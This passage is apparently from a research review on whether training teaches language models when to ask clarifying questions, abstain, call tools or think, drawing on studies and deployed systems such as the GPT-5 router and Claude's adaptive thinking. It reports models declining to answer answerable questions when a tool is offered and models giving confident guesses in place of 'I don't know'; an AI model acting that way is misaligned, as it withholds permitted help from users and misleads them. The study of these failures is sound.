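Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, judged a model's response by how the exchange ended. They used factual questions that people had typed into Google, many with several accepted answers because annotators had understood them differently. For each accepted answer, they simulated a user who wanted it. When the model asked a clarifying question, a second model replied as each user, and a third gave each user a final answer. The clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. Direct answers were scored the same way, and a clarifying question was preferred only if it satisfied more users.

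The researchers used these scores to choose pairs for DPO. For comparison, they ranked the same clarifying questions with Starling, a reward model trained on more than 3.8 million judgements of single turns. The table shows how well the final answers matched the ones users wanted (F1, out of 100) for models that always asked a question first.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
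| Ranked by single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Ranked by result for simulated users | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The single-turn reward model helped Llama 2 but did little for the other two models, while judging by results helped all three. Besides the difference in timing, judging by results also used the right answers, so its signal is closer to a verifiable reward than to a general preference. Another look-ahead method, which used the probability the model gave to the right answers, did slightly worse than the single-turn reward model on Llama 2.

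The models in the table had to ask a question, so the table measures the quality of their questions. Zhang and colleagues also trained models that could either ask or answer, using DPO pairs that compared questions with direct answers. After this training, Llama 2 asked a question on 56 per cent of prompts, up from 12 per cent. By the researchers' standard, it should have answered directly when the prompt was unambiguous and its answer would be correct. It made the right choice 61.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.4 per cent for a policy that asked equally often but at random. Measured against human labels of which prompts were ambiguous, it scored 53.7 per cent and the random policy 52.1. A separate model trained to predict whether a question was necessary scored 59.0 on the same labels. Judging questions by their results therefore made the model ask much more often, but it chose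 when to ask only a little better than the random policy did.

The simulated users may have made clarifying questions look too useful. Even on unambiguous prompts, Llama 2 scored 38.3 when it always asked a question and 25.4 when it answered directly. The simulated users knew the answers, and although the researchers removed replies that stated them outright, subtler hints may have remained.

Wu and colleagues applied the idea to longer conversations about documents, code and mathematics. GPT-4o-mini played a user with a hidden goal and continued the conversation for a few turns after each candidate response. The response's reward was the average, over these simulated conversations, of

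task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement

Here λ sets the penalty for long conversations, and engagement is a rating from 0 to 1 given by a language model. Asking questions can raise this rating whether or not they are useful, so this is partly direct training in asking.

Their comparison on document editing more clearly isolates the value of looking ahead than the work on factual questions does. They trained some versions on immediate rewards, including one that combined the same terms for success, length and engagement. All the versions that looked ahead did better than these on document quality and conversation length.

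After DPO training on this reward, Llama-3.1-8B reached the correct answer in 16.5 per cent of simulated mathematics conversations, compared with 11.0 per cent for the untrained model and 12.5 per cent for the untrained model when prompted to ask questions. The trained model's conversations were also shorter, at 2,370 tokens instead of 3,400. In a study with 201 people, participants who wrote a document with the trained assistant took 10.4 per cent less time than those who used the original model, and 15.6 per cent less than those whose assistant had only been prompted to ask questions. One participant complained that the prompted assistant "asked me the same questions over and over".

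Wu and colleagues then took a model trained only on the coding task and tested it on questions about short texts, some of them labelled ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 52.8 per cent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3 per cent before training. It also asked on 27.7 per cent of the clear questions, which it should have answered directly, up from 9.6 per cent. Training multiplied the odds of asking by 5.8 on ambiguous questions and by 3.6 on clear ones. The model learned some sensitivity to ambiguity, but much of what it learned was a general tendency to ask.

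### When "I don't know" pays

A model abstains when it declines to give a definite answer, for example by saying that it doesn't know or that the question rests on a mistake. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common tests discourage this by giving "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and the other two earn 0, even a wild guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

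A penalty for mistakes changes that. Suppose a wrong answer costs k points and abstaining still earns 0. A model that has a probability p of being right expects

p − k(1 − p)

from answering. This is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50 per cent confident. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75 per cent and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90 per cent. (Kalai and colleagues pair the 75 per cent threshold with a penalty of 2, but their own formula gives 3.) They propose stating the threshold in the question, so that a model can adjust to it.

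"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth is WildBench, a chat test on which a language model grades responses from 1 to 10. Its grading instructions suggest that admitting ignorance could score lower than a fair response with made-up facts. Although benchmarks are not training rewards, developers choose training methods partly by benchmark results, and many verifiable rewards use the same all-or-nothing scoring.

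A preference judge could penalise mistakes heavily, but only the ones the judge notices. Suppose the judge catches a fraction d of wrong answers and takes the rest for right ones. Answering then pays when

p > 1 − 1/[d(1 + k)]

With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75 per cent if the judge catches every mistake and 50 per cent if the judge catches half. If the judge catches only a quarter, the threshold falls to zero and the model should always answer. Raising the penalty to 9 would lift that threshold to 60 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if the judge caught every mistake. The incentive to abstain is therefore weakest on the questions whose answers are hardest to check.

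The model also needs an accurate estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where its confidence closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards. But they also cite studies in which training on human or AI preferences reduced false claims, so their argument does not imply that preference training makes a model more likely to present guesses as facts.

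### Evidence that preference data helped

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, provides the best counter-evidence. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with ones to which a model shouldn't give a definite answer. The models included versions of Tülu 3 from successive stages of training. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each version abstained, and its percentage accuracy on the answerable ones.

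| Stage of training | Abstained, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Abstained, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 44 | 42 | 49 | 50 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43 | 65 | 57 | 70 |
| DPO on preferences | 53 | 74 | 67 | 79 |
| Verifiable rewards | 51 | 75 | 66 | 79 |

DPO raised abstention by ten points at both sizes. Accuracy also rose by nine points, so the models did not merely become more reluctant to answer. The judges had seen only finished responses, but that may be enough for many of these questions. One type is like "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?", and a judge can easily see that a response should object to the wings.

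The improvement has other possible explanations. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as abstaining if it adds enough caveats or sets out several points of view, and judges' preference for long responses could have encouraged both. Some of the preference pairs may also have specifically dealt with uncertainty, in which case the improvement was not emergent.

Questions with missing details were an exception, as the 8-billion-parameter model abstained on them less often after the full course of training than before it. One such question might ask how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The sharpest fall came during supervised fine-tuning, so the main cause was probably not judges favoring responses that look complete because they assume a weight. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few such prompts.

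Training for reasoning hurt abstention more. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B abstained on 46 per cent of the questions where it should have, compared with 66 per cent for the instruction-tuned Llama model it was built from. The reasoning model s1.1 abstained on 43 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B, from which it was built. Preference training is an unlikely cause, since the DeepSeek model learned to reason from R1's outputs, and R1 had learned mainly from verifiable rewards. The final stage of Tülu 3 also used verifiable rewards, but abstention fell by only one or two points.

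When the researchers let s1.1 think for longer, its accuracy rose on answerable mathematics problems, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another. Thinking longer can therefore make a model worse on unanswerable problems even if it helps on answerable ones. A reward for correct answers can't teach a model this if every training problem has an answer. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort, so longer thinking does not always reduce abstention.

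The reasoning models often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their thinking. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. They had not learned to use this information to decide when to abstain, and training on correct answers had done little to teach them.

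### Unnecessary and missing tool calls

A search or other tool call is useful when it improves the response enough to justify the delay and expense. Models often make such calls when there is nothing to gain. *SMART* (2025) describes a test of two systems, XAgent and AgentGPT, on 50 school mathematics problems that a model could solve without tools. Both systems were told to use tools only when necessary, but they still tended to use them and took about ten times as long as GPT alone. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that leading models with only irrelevant tools available called one 19.8 per cent of the time on average, and that the error rate for open-source models reached 37.5 per cent.

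Discouraging tool use leads models to make the opposite mistake and skip calls they need. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), prompts that discouraged tool use reduced calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones, and each call skipped on a hard task lowered accuracy more than one skipped on an easy task. Reasoning before deciding whether to call a tool could also lower accuracy sharply. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 per cent because the model described the calls in words and almost never made a valid one.

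Offering a tool can also stop a model from answering, even when the model doesn't call it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested six models on questions they could answer from their own knowledge, and found that offering a tool cut the share they answered from 98.2 to 63.5 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share fell from 99.4 to 23.4 per cent, but it called the tool in only 7.8 per cent of trials. It must have neither answered nor called the tool in more than two thirds of trials, so counting unnecessary calls would have missed most of its failures.

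These results are hard to trace to a training signal because they come from finished models whose developers combined several kinds of training. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 Instruct models with repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so both the preferences and the fine-tuning examples could have contributed to their mistakes. A preference signal could allow both needless and missing searches if the judge sees only the finished response. Such a judge can't see that the model made a needless search, and can penalise a missing one only if the response contains a mistake that the judge notices.

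### What the judge has to see

A general preference signal seems to teach a model to make a decision well mainly when the judge can see the decision's consequences. This explains why longer conversations gave a better training signal for asking questions, and why preference data could improve abstention on questions with obvious false premises. However, judgements of single turns improved Llama 2's questions a little, perhaps because a judge can recognise a well-aimed question without reading the reply. Showing the judge the consequences is not enough either, since models trained on the results of their questions still chose when to ask only slightly better than chance, or asked far too often when nothing was ambiguous.

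When a model chooses to think, the benefit appears in the finished response, so a judge can reward it without waiting for another turn. But the judge can't see the extra work involved, just as it can't see the extra work of a needless search.

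## What deployed systems show

Hundreds of millions of people have used deployed systems that choose when to reason, which makes these systems the largest trial of whether a broad signal can teach that choice. Users wait for the responses, so their behaviour can reflect delays that someone judging only finished responses would not see. The results are hard to interpret because companies describe what their systems do in far more detail than how they trained them.

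### ChatGPT in early 2023

ChatGPT had no thinking block in its first months, so any reasoning appeared in the response itself. In *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested when it reasoned without being told to. They asked it questions from 12 datasets in three ways: alone; with words that push for an immediate answer, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is"; and with "Let's think step by step". The table gives the percentage of correct answers on six of the datasets.

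| Task | Bare question | Push for an immediate answer | "Step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.8 | 44.0 | 74.4 |
| Arithmetic stories (MultiArith) | 91.8 | 79.0 | 96.0 |
| Working out dates | 68.0 | 46.1 | 70.7 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 27.7 | 30.7 | 58.9 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 2.6 | 1.0 | 70.4 |
| Tracking coin flips | 20.0 | 31.4 | 34.0 |

ChatGPT wrote out its steps on arithmetic problems without being told to, and adding the instruction helped little. The same instruction had raised the MultiArith score of its predecessor, GPT-3, from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. ChatGPT still needed the instruction on some other tasks. When asked which ball Bob held after three swaps between players, it immediately named the wrong one. With the instruction, it traced the swaps and answered correctly.

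These numbers are evidence that ChatGPT did not choose when to reason based on how much it would help. On GSM8K, ChatGPT scored about 32 points higher when it was free to reason than when the prompt pushed for an immediate answer. On shuffled objects, the instruction to reason raised its score by about 31 points. Reasoning helped about equally on both tasks, but ChatGPT did it by default only on GSM8K. The largest gain, 68 points, came on the letter puzzles, where it also failed to reason unprompted. The comparison is rough because the added words may have affected more than the reasoning.

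Chen and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's training had paired arithmetic problems with an instruction to reason, and that the model had in effect memorised the instruction and followed it whenever it recognised arithmetic. They also suspect that some of the arithmetic datasets were in its training data, because OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-4 learned from GSM8K problems. Either explanation would make the behaviour a cue-based heuristic. The scores on date questions complicate this a little, because they follow the same pattern as those on GSM8K, so ChatGPT may have been reasoning about dates unprompted too. Chen and colleagues report accuracy and a few sample responses, but not how often the responses included reasoning steps, so their results don't show whether it was.

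Preference training could also have caused the behaviour, though Chen and colleagues did not test this. ChatGPT's training included human feedback, and the people who ranked responses may have preferred worked solutions to answers without working. They could see the steps, so they may have rewarded the steps themselves. Letter puzzles were probably rare among the requests they judged.

A test of pure calculation showed more selective behaviour. According to *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023), when the prompt was just "Calculate:", ChatGPT wrote out steps for long expressions and answered easy ones directly. It got 74 per cent right this way, compared with 66 per cent when told to solve the problems step by step. So it wasn't simply reasoning whenever a problem contained numbers. But length is also a surface cue, and worked solutions in the training data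 could have taught the model to write out steps for long sums.

### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, from August 2025, describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a separate router that picks between them. The router chooses based on the type of conversation, its complexity, any need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI said it trained the router continuously on "real signals", including when users switched models, how often they preferred each response, and measured correctness.

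These signals are broad, because nobody has to label a request as needing reasoning. Preference rates compare whole responses, and correctness checks apply to the answer. A user switching models is more direct evidence about the routing, but the user may only have disliked the reply's tone.

However, the signals train a router, whose only output is a choice of model. Training it therefore directly trains the decision about when to reason, even when the signals are general. In ordinary preference training, one score has to shape both that decision and the rest of the response. If the router worked well, that would suggest that user behaviour contains useful information about when to reason, but it would not show that a language model could extract the same information from preference rewards on its responses.

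The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes RouteLLM, a published router that uses preferences between competing responses to learn when to choose a strong model over a weaker, cheaper one. Suppose such a router predicts that the strong model would win 52 per cent of comparisons on "hello" and 85 per cent on the nurses' rota. If the developer requires at least 70 per cent, only the rota goes to the strong model.

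The survey also notes that developers typically train routers on data in which every candidate model has answered every query, and that this data is expensive to collect. ChatGPT users normally see one response, so developers can learn little from their reactions about how the other model would have done. A user who doesn't notice that the fast model's fluent answer is wrong has no reason to switch models.

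OpenAI has not made public how it combined its three signals. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, from the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the router's architecture and the training methods among the details OpenAI did not disclose.

Early users found the router inconsistent. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, quotes Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, calling GPT-5 "somewhat arbitrary about deciding what a hard problem is". It treated one of his requests as easy about two thirds of the time, though the benefit of thinking was the same on every attempt. A router might be designed to vary its choice, to gather data or because the two models were about equally good, but Mollick considered the variation a problem for serious users.

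Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that many users resented the loss of control, and that OpenAI said it had fixed faulty routing. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist whose lab studies routers, believed the system sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, but he couldn't confirm it. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes*, some users also suspected OpenAI of sending expensive requests to cheap models. OpenAI responded to the criticism by letting users choose among the Auto, Fast and Thinking modes.

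Some of the switching was unrelated to difficulty. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a test in which sensitive or emotional messages could go to a reasoning model (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 3 October the company began sending conversations that showed acute distress to the fast model instead, because an update had made it equally good at handling them. An outside observer could have mistaken this rule change for something the router had learned.

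### The withdrawal for free users

Soon after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent among free users, and from 7 to 24 per cent among Plus subscribers. So the router led to far more reasoning than users had chosen for themselves. The figures don't show whether the router chose the right requests, since one that picked 7 per cent of messages at random could have produced a similar rise.

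On 11 December 2025, OpenAI announced that it was "removing automatic model switching for reasoning" for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. These users got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected reasoning themselves. Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching.

The reasons for the router's withdrawal are less certain than the withdrawal itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarises reporting by WIRED. OpenAI told WIRED that user feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. Only one source, who was unnamed, is cited as saying that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users. The source blamed the minutes that reasoning models can take, and The Decoder gives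 no figure for the fall. It adds that reasoning is expensive to run, which would have been a reason to withdraw the router even if users had liked it.

If the unnamed source is right, the router's training may have missed an important drawback of reasoning: some users give up waiting and don't come back the next day. Such users neither switch models nor express a preference between responses. OpenAI's list of signals was not necessarily complete, so the router may have learned from departures as well. In that case, we would expect it to have reduced reasoning for impatient users on its own. Perhaps it did, and OpenAI still found the result too slow or too expensive.

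OpenAI had planned from the start to merge the two models, but in the meantime it moved towards letting users choose. Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026), a copy of a March announcement, lists three main options for paying users: Instant, Thinking and Pro. Automatic switching was now an option in a settings menu, and Free and Go users could turn on thinking from another menu.

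In October 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 to ordinary chat, with a version called Sol for paying users and one called Luna for Free and Go users. The October entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* mentions reasoning levels from Instant to Extra High. A month earlier, OpenAI had given voice chat users the same controls over model and reasoning effort as in text chat. Users therefore make some of the choices that the router used to make. The October entry does not explain whether GPT-6 can skip thinking at a given level, or how it would have learned to.

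GPT-6 can also begin a response while it is still thinking and add to it later, so the user can start reading without waiting for it to finish thinking. A count of how often GPT-6 thinks before responding would therefore miss the thinking it does partway through a response.

### Claude's adaptive thinking

Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, *Steering thinking*, describes "adaptive" thinking, in which the model that writes the response also decides, for each request, whether to think and how much. A simple factual question may get a direct response, while a difficult debugging task triggers thinking. Claude can also think between calls to software tools.

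Developers influence whether Claude thinks by choosing one of five effort levels. At the top two, max and xhigh, Claude always thinks. At the default level, high, it "almost always thinks". At medium it may skip thinking for simple queries, and at low it skips thinking for simple tasks where speed matters most. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, Amazon's guide to using somewhat older Claude models on its cloud service, is inconsistent about the high level, with "almost always" in the main text and "always" in the table.

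When a model thinks before almost every response, there is little evidence about when it skips thinking. If Claude answers a greeting directly at low effort, that is one piece of evidence, but the default setting may produce hardly any. At the default setting, Claude mainly varies how much it thinks.

Wording also affects whether a model thinks before answering. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message to encourage thinking, or "Answer directly without deliberating" to suppress it. It warns that the effect can depend on the exact phrasing, and advises developers to measure how often the model thinks, along with response quality, latency and token use. A model can follow such requests and still have a good policy for when to think. But if two phrasings of the same guidance have different effects, the model is responding to more than the benefit of thinking.

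Hallie (2026), who works on Anthropic's coding tool, explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that the model receives the effort level along with the prompt and "was trained to understand how to behave at each effort level". The model's response to the setting is therefore a deliberate result of training rather than emergent. Hallie adds that the team watches for overthinking during training because it makes the model less effective.

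The effort setting also affects Claude's other choices. At higher effort, Claude reads more files, runs more tests and checks more of its work. At lower effort, it tends to ask the user for context instead of using tokens to find it. If Claude thinks less at low effort, that may be because Anthropic trained it to do less work of every kind, without training it specifically on when to think.

One way to train such behaviour would be to penalise thinking by different amounts at different effort levels. As in the earlier calculation with a weak drift penalty, even a small penalty for thinking can nearly eliminate it where it helps little and hardly affect it where it helps a lot. A model trained with this penalty only at low effort would behave much as Anthropic describes. This is only a guess, because neither Hallie nor the documentation identifies the training signal, which could have come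 from preferences, automatic checks, written examples or a mixture. They also don't specify whether Claude was trained separately on which prompts to think about at a given level.

Hallie describes the default effort as the level at which Claude scales its token use to what most people would want to spend on a task. This reflects a judgement about users' preferences, but Anthropic could have made that judgement by choosing a setting after training, so it doesn't imply that the model learned those preferences.

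### Thinking budgets in Gemini and Qwen3

Google's Gemini 2.5 models, released in 2025, offered a similar feature called dynamic thinking, in which the model adjusted how much it thought based on the request. Developers could instead set a budget, a limit on the number of thinking tokens.

Qwen3 also has a thinking budget, and Alibaba has published more about how it arose. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report*, when the thinking reaches the user's limit, software stops it and inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the model must give its solution now. The model then answers from its unfinished thinking. The report states that this ability "is not explicitly trained but emerges naturally" from a stage of fine-tuning on examples with and without thinking.

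The ability to respond from partial thinking seems emergent by the definition used here, if the report's account is complete, because the fine-tuning examples covered only the two extremes and the model also handled cases in between. But the software controls when thinking stops, so the decision to stop isn't emergent. The ability also didn't come from preference training, since the stage was supervised fine-tuning.

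Qwen3's final stage of reinforcement learning included preference training. The stage covered more than 20 kinds of task and took rewards from rules, a language model that compared responses with reference answers, and a reward model trained on human preferences, which scored responses to open-ended requests. In the same stage, Alibaba trained the models to obey the flags that turn thinking on and off. Thinking was the default when a request had no flag. Because the developers had set when Qwen3 should think, preference training could teach it little about that choice.

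The test results suggest that this default was often unnecessary. The table gives scores for the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, in each mode.

| Test | Thinking | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 85.7 | 40.1 |
| Creative writing | 84.6 | 80.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 92.7 | 89.2 |
| Simple constraints (IFEval) | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| Chat requests (Arena-Hard) | 95.6 | 96.1 |

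On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the responses, thinking made almost no difference to the scores. They are close to the maximum, which may hide a small benefit. Still, a reward model that scored responses similarly would provide little training signal to change how often Qwen3 thinks on such requests. Thinking could also make no difference on many AIME problems, despite its large average benefit there.

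*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of two small Qwen models, the thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, which kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens on a noticeable share of prompts. The developers of Mellum2, another language model, had to limit thinking to 32,000 tokens to get usable scores. Being able to answer after such an interruption doesn't mean a model can stop at the right point on its own. Larger Qwen models stopped much more reliably. The developers suspect that the smallest models had too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs, but they had no firm explanation.

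Cutting off a model's thinking from outside can also give different results from switching it off. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested models on questions about images and video, and stopped their thinking after fixed numbers of tokens without telling them the limit. With a limit of zero, the newer Qwen3.8-27B and several Gemma models were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than with thinking switched off. The models generated no thinking in either case, but the prompts differed by a line about reasoning effort for Qwen3.8-27B and a thinking flag for the Gemma models. Using the zero-token condition as the baseline would therefore overstate the benefit of thinking for these models.

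### Changing defaults and undisclosed training

A company can change how much a system thinks without changing the system's name. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It accidentally shortened the Extended setting too, and did not restore it until 4 February. In the meantime, a user who asked the same question on the Extended setting would have got less thinking than before, and could easily have mistaken this for a sign that the question had become easier for the model.

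OpenAI described its deliberate adjustments as the result of continuing experiments on the balance between quality and speed. If a company studies its users and then changes a default by hand, their preferences can affect how long the system thinks without teaching the model anything. The system would suit its users better, but the model might be no better at telling which prompts need thought.

OpenAI removed the original GPT-5 models from ChatGPT in February 2026, about six months after launch, so nobody can now repeat Mollick's observation on the system he used. Researchers can at least return to the same parameters with open models such as Qwen3.

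Public statements are most useful for ruling out that a behaviour was an accidental result of general preference training. Anthropic has disclosed training on effort levels and Alibaba has disclosed training on flags, so the corresponding behaviours cannot be credited to general preferences. A company's silence is much weaker evidence that a behaviour was accidental, since the company may have trained it directly without saying so. Failures can be informative even when the training is secret. For example, early ChatGPT's failure to reason about shuffled balls is evidence that it had not learned to reason when reasoning would help.

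Developers probably already have the records needed to test whether general preference training teaches a model when to reason. They could give the same prompts to versions of a model saved just before and just after that training, let each version choose whether to think, and publish how often each did, along with any rewards or examples aimed at that choice. Outsiders can count how often a finished model such as Claude thinks and run controlled tests of overthinking, but the model's behaviour alone doesn't show which stage of training produced it.

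## Tests that separate a policy from a heuristic

A model can think often on hard prompts and rarely on easy ones without choosing well when to think. Suppose it receives 60 easy prompts and 40 hard ones. It answers 95 per cent of the easy prompts correctly with or without thinking. It answers 40 per cent of the hard prompts correctly when it responds directly and 80 per cent when it thinks. Each correct answer scores 1 point, and thinking deducts 0.05 points per prompt.

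A perfect chooser would select reasoning only for the 40 hard prompts. A keyword rule that triggers reasoning whenever a prompt contains a word such as "prove" or "schedule" might select 30 hard prompts and 10 easy ones. If users phrased the same requests differently, those words might appear in 10 hard prompts and 30 easy ones.

| Decision rule | Hard prompts it thinks on | Easy prompts it thinks on | Thinking rate | Average score |
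|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always think | 40 | 60 | 100% | 0.84 |
| Never think | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.73 |
| Perfect chooser | 40 | 0 | 40% | 0.87 |
| Keyword rule | 30 | 10 | 40% | 0.83 |
| Keyword rule after rewording | 10 | 30 | 40% | 0.75 |
| Random choice | 16 | 24 | 40% | 0.77 |

The last four rows have the same thinking rate, so that rate cannot distinguish a perfect chooser from a random one. Comparing the rates on easy and hard prompts helps but is not sufficient. Before the rewording, the keyword rule thinks on 75 per cent of the hard prompts and 17 per cent of the easy ones, yet it scores slightly less than a model that always thinks. After the rewording, it does worse than chance. Many of the training experiments present a similar gap between hard and easy prompts as evidence that a model is selective.

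### What each test can rule out

| Test | What a benefit-tracking policy would do | What the test can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Change the wording but not the benefit, or the benefit but hardly the wording | Follow the benefit | Reliance on the cues that changed |
| Change the price of thinking | Give up the least useful thinking first | A fixed rule that ignores the price |
| Give the same prompts to models of different ability | Think where that particular model gains | A rule based on general difficulty |
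| Compare each choice with the best one for that prompt | Lose little | Selectivity that doesn't improve results |
| Change the model's internal activity | Change its choice when its estimate of the benefit changes | The possibility that the estimate exists but has no effect |

In the example, raising the penalty for thinking to 0.5 would outweigh its benefit even on the hard prompts, where that benefit is 0.4. The perfect chooser would stop thinking and score 0.73, while the original keyword rule would still trigger thinking on the same prompts and score 0.65.

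A change in the model's ability has a similar effect. Suppose a stronger model gets 78 per cent of the hard prompts right when it answers directly and 80 per cent when it thinks first. These prompts are still harder than the others, but the benefit of thinking is now only 0.02, which is less than the penalty of 0.05, so this model should answer them all directly.

The comparison with the best choice for each prompt needs a lot of data. If a model is right about half the time in both modes, 16 responses to a prompt in each mode leave a standard error of about 18 percentage points on the difference, which is far larger than a reasoning penalty of 0.05. Researchers can also overestimate how well the best choice would do if they use the same responses to pick the better mode and to score it. With one response per mode in this example, at least one of the two will be right 75 per cent of the time,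 but no way of choosing in advance could be right more than 50 per cent of the time.

### Too much thinking and too little

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on questions where thinking should help very little and others where it should help a lot. The simple set has 133 easy mathematics problems and 1,327 general questions, such as the length in centimetres of a one-metre rod. It includes a general question only if Llama-4-Maverick, a Meta model that doesn't think, gave the expected answer in all eight attempts. The hard set has 550 puzzles and 60 competition problems. It includes only types of problem on which a small Qwen3 model with thinking scored over ten points higher than a Qwen3 model more than 100 times its size without thinking.

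On the simple set, a correct answer in effect earns 1 point minus 0.001 points per thinking token, and nothing once it uses 1,000 tokens. On the hard set, only accuracy counts. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two results, which stays close to the lower one.

| Model | Accuracy, simple set (%) | Thinking tokens, simple set | Score, simple set | Accuracy, hard set (%) | Overall score |
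|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, direct | 95.9 | 0 | 95.8 | 14.0 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 98.1 | 1,588 | 16.3 | 47.7 | 24.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.1 | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
| o3 | 97.5 | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0 | 71.1 |

OpenAI's o3 had the best overall score, ahead of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company. Qwen3-8B did about equally badly in its two modes, for opposite reasons. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

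The benchmark mostly measures how long models think, since every thinking model averaged at least 100 tokens of thinking on the simple set. It also can't easily separate a policy from a heuristic. The two sets differ in subject and style, so a model could do well simply by recognising a puzzle.

The same weakness affects the benchmark's test of routing. Aggarwal and colleagues used an open router to label each question as simple or complex and turn thinking off or on in Qwen3 models to match. Averaged over these models, the overall score was 46.9 with the router, 24.3 with thinking always on, and 61.2 with an ideal router. The real router kept most of the accuracy on the hard set but used 57 per cent of the usual thinking tokens on the simple one. The ideal router turned thinking off for the whole simple set and on for the whole hard set, regardless of how much thinking would help on each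 question. A keyword rule that identified which set a question came from would match it exactly.

A smaller experiment provides better evidence about cues. The researchers added irrelevant options to multiple-choice questions, and thinking grew by about 42 tokens per added option, or roughly 340 tokens from four options to 12. Dismissing each new option may justify a few more tokens, but the options had no bearing on the answer, so thinking length depended on a surface feature.

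The models also did more thinking on questions with numeric answers than on other kinds, even though many required only simple facts. In four of the five models, the thinking didn't make these answers more accurate. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics had led the models to treat numbers as a sign of difficult calculation. This comparison is less controlled than the one with extra options, because the questions differed in more than the type of answer.

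They also report that models thought longer about engineering than history, but found no significant link across subjects between the length of thinking and its benefit. The lack of a link is weaker evidence than it seems, because every general question had passed a filter for easiness, so thinking had hardly any benefit in any subject.

### Questions with a missing premise

Removing one fact from a question barely changes its wording but can make long thinking useless. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, took 582 school mathematics questions and deleted a number needed to answer each one. A sensible response would point out the gap or ask for the number. The table gives the average output length, including any thinking, and the share of incomplete questions that the model declined to answer.

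| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, incomplete question | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

On incomplete questions, GPT-4o, which had no separate thinking stage, wrote about as much as usual and abstained nearly half the time. R1 wrote more than twice as much as usual and abstained on only a sixth of them. On bare formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b), R1 wrote 4,757 tokens on average and abstained 6 per cent of the time.

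These results count against the simplest kind of heuristic, in which thinking length depends only on features such as topic or prompt length. If R1 used such a heuristic, deleting one number would hardly have changed how long it thought. But R1 thought longer when the question had no answer, whereas a policy that tracked the benefit of thinking would have made it think less. One explanation is that R1 had learned to keep thinking until it found an answer it was confident in, which would be a heuristic with its cue in the model's own reasoning rather than in the prompt. That would work well if almost every training problem had an answer, but it would fail on these questions.

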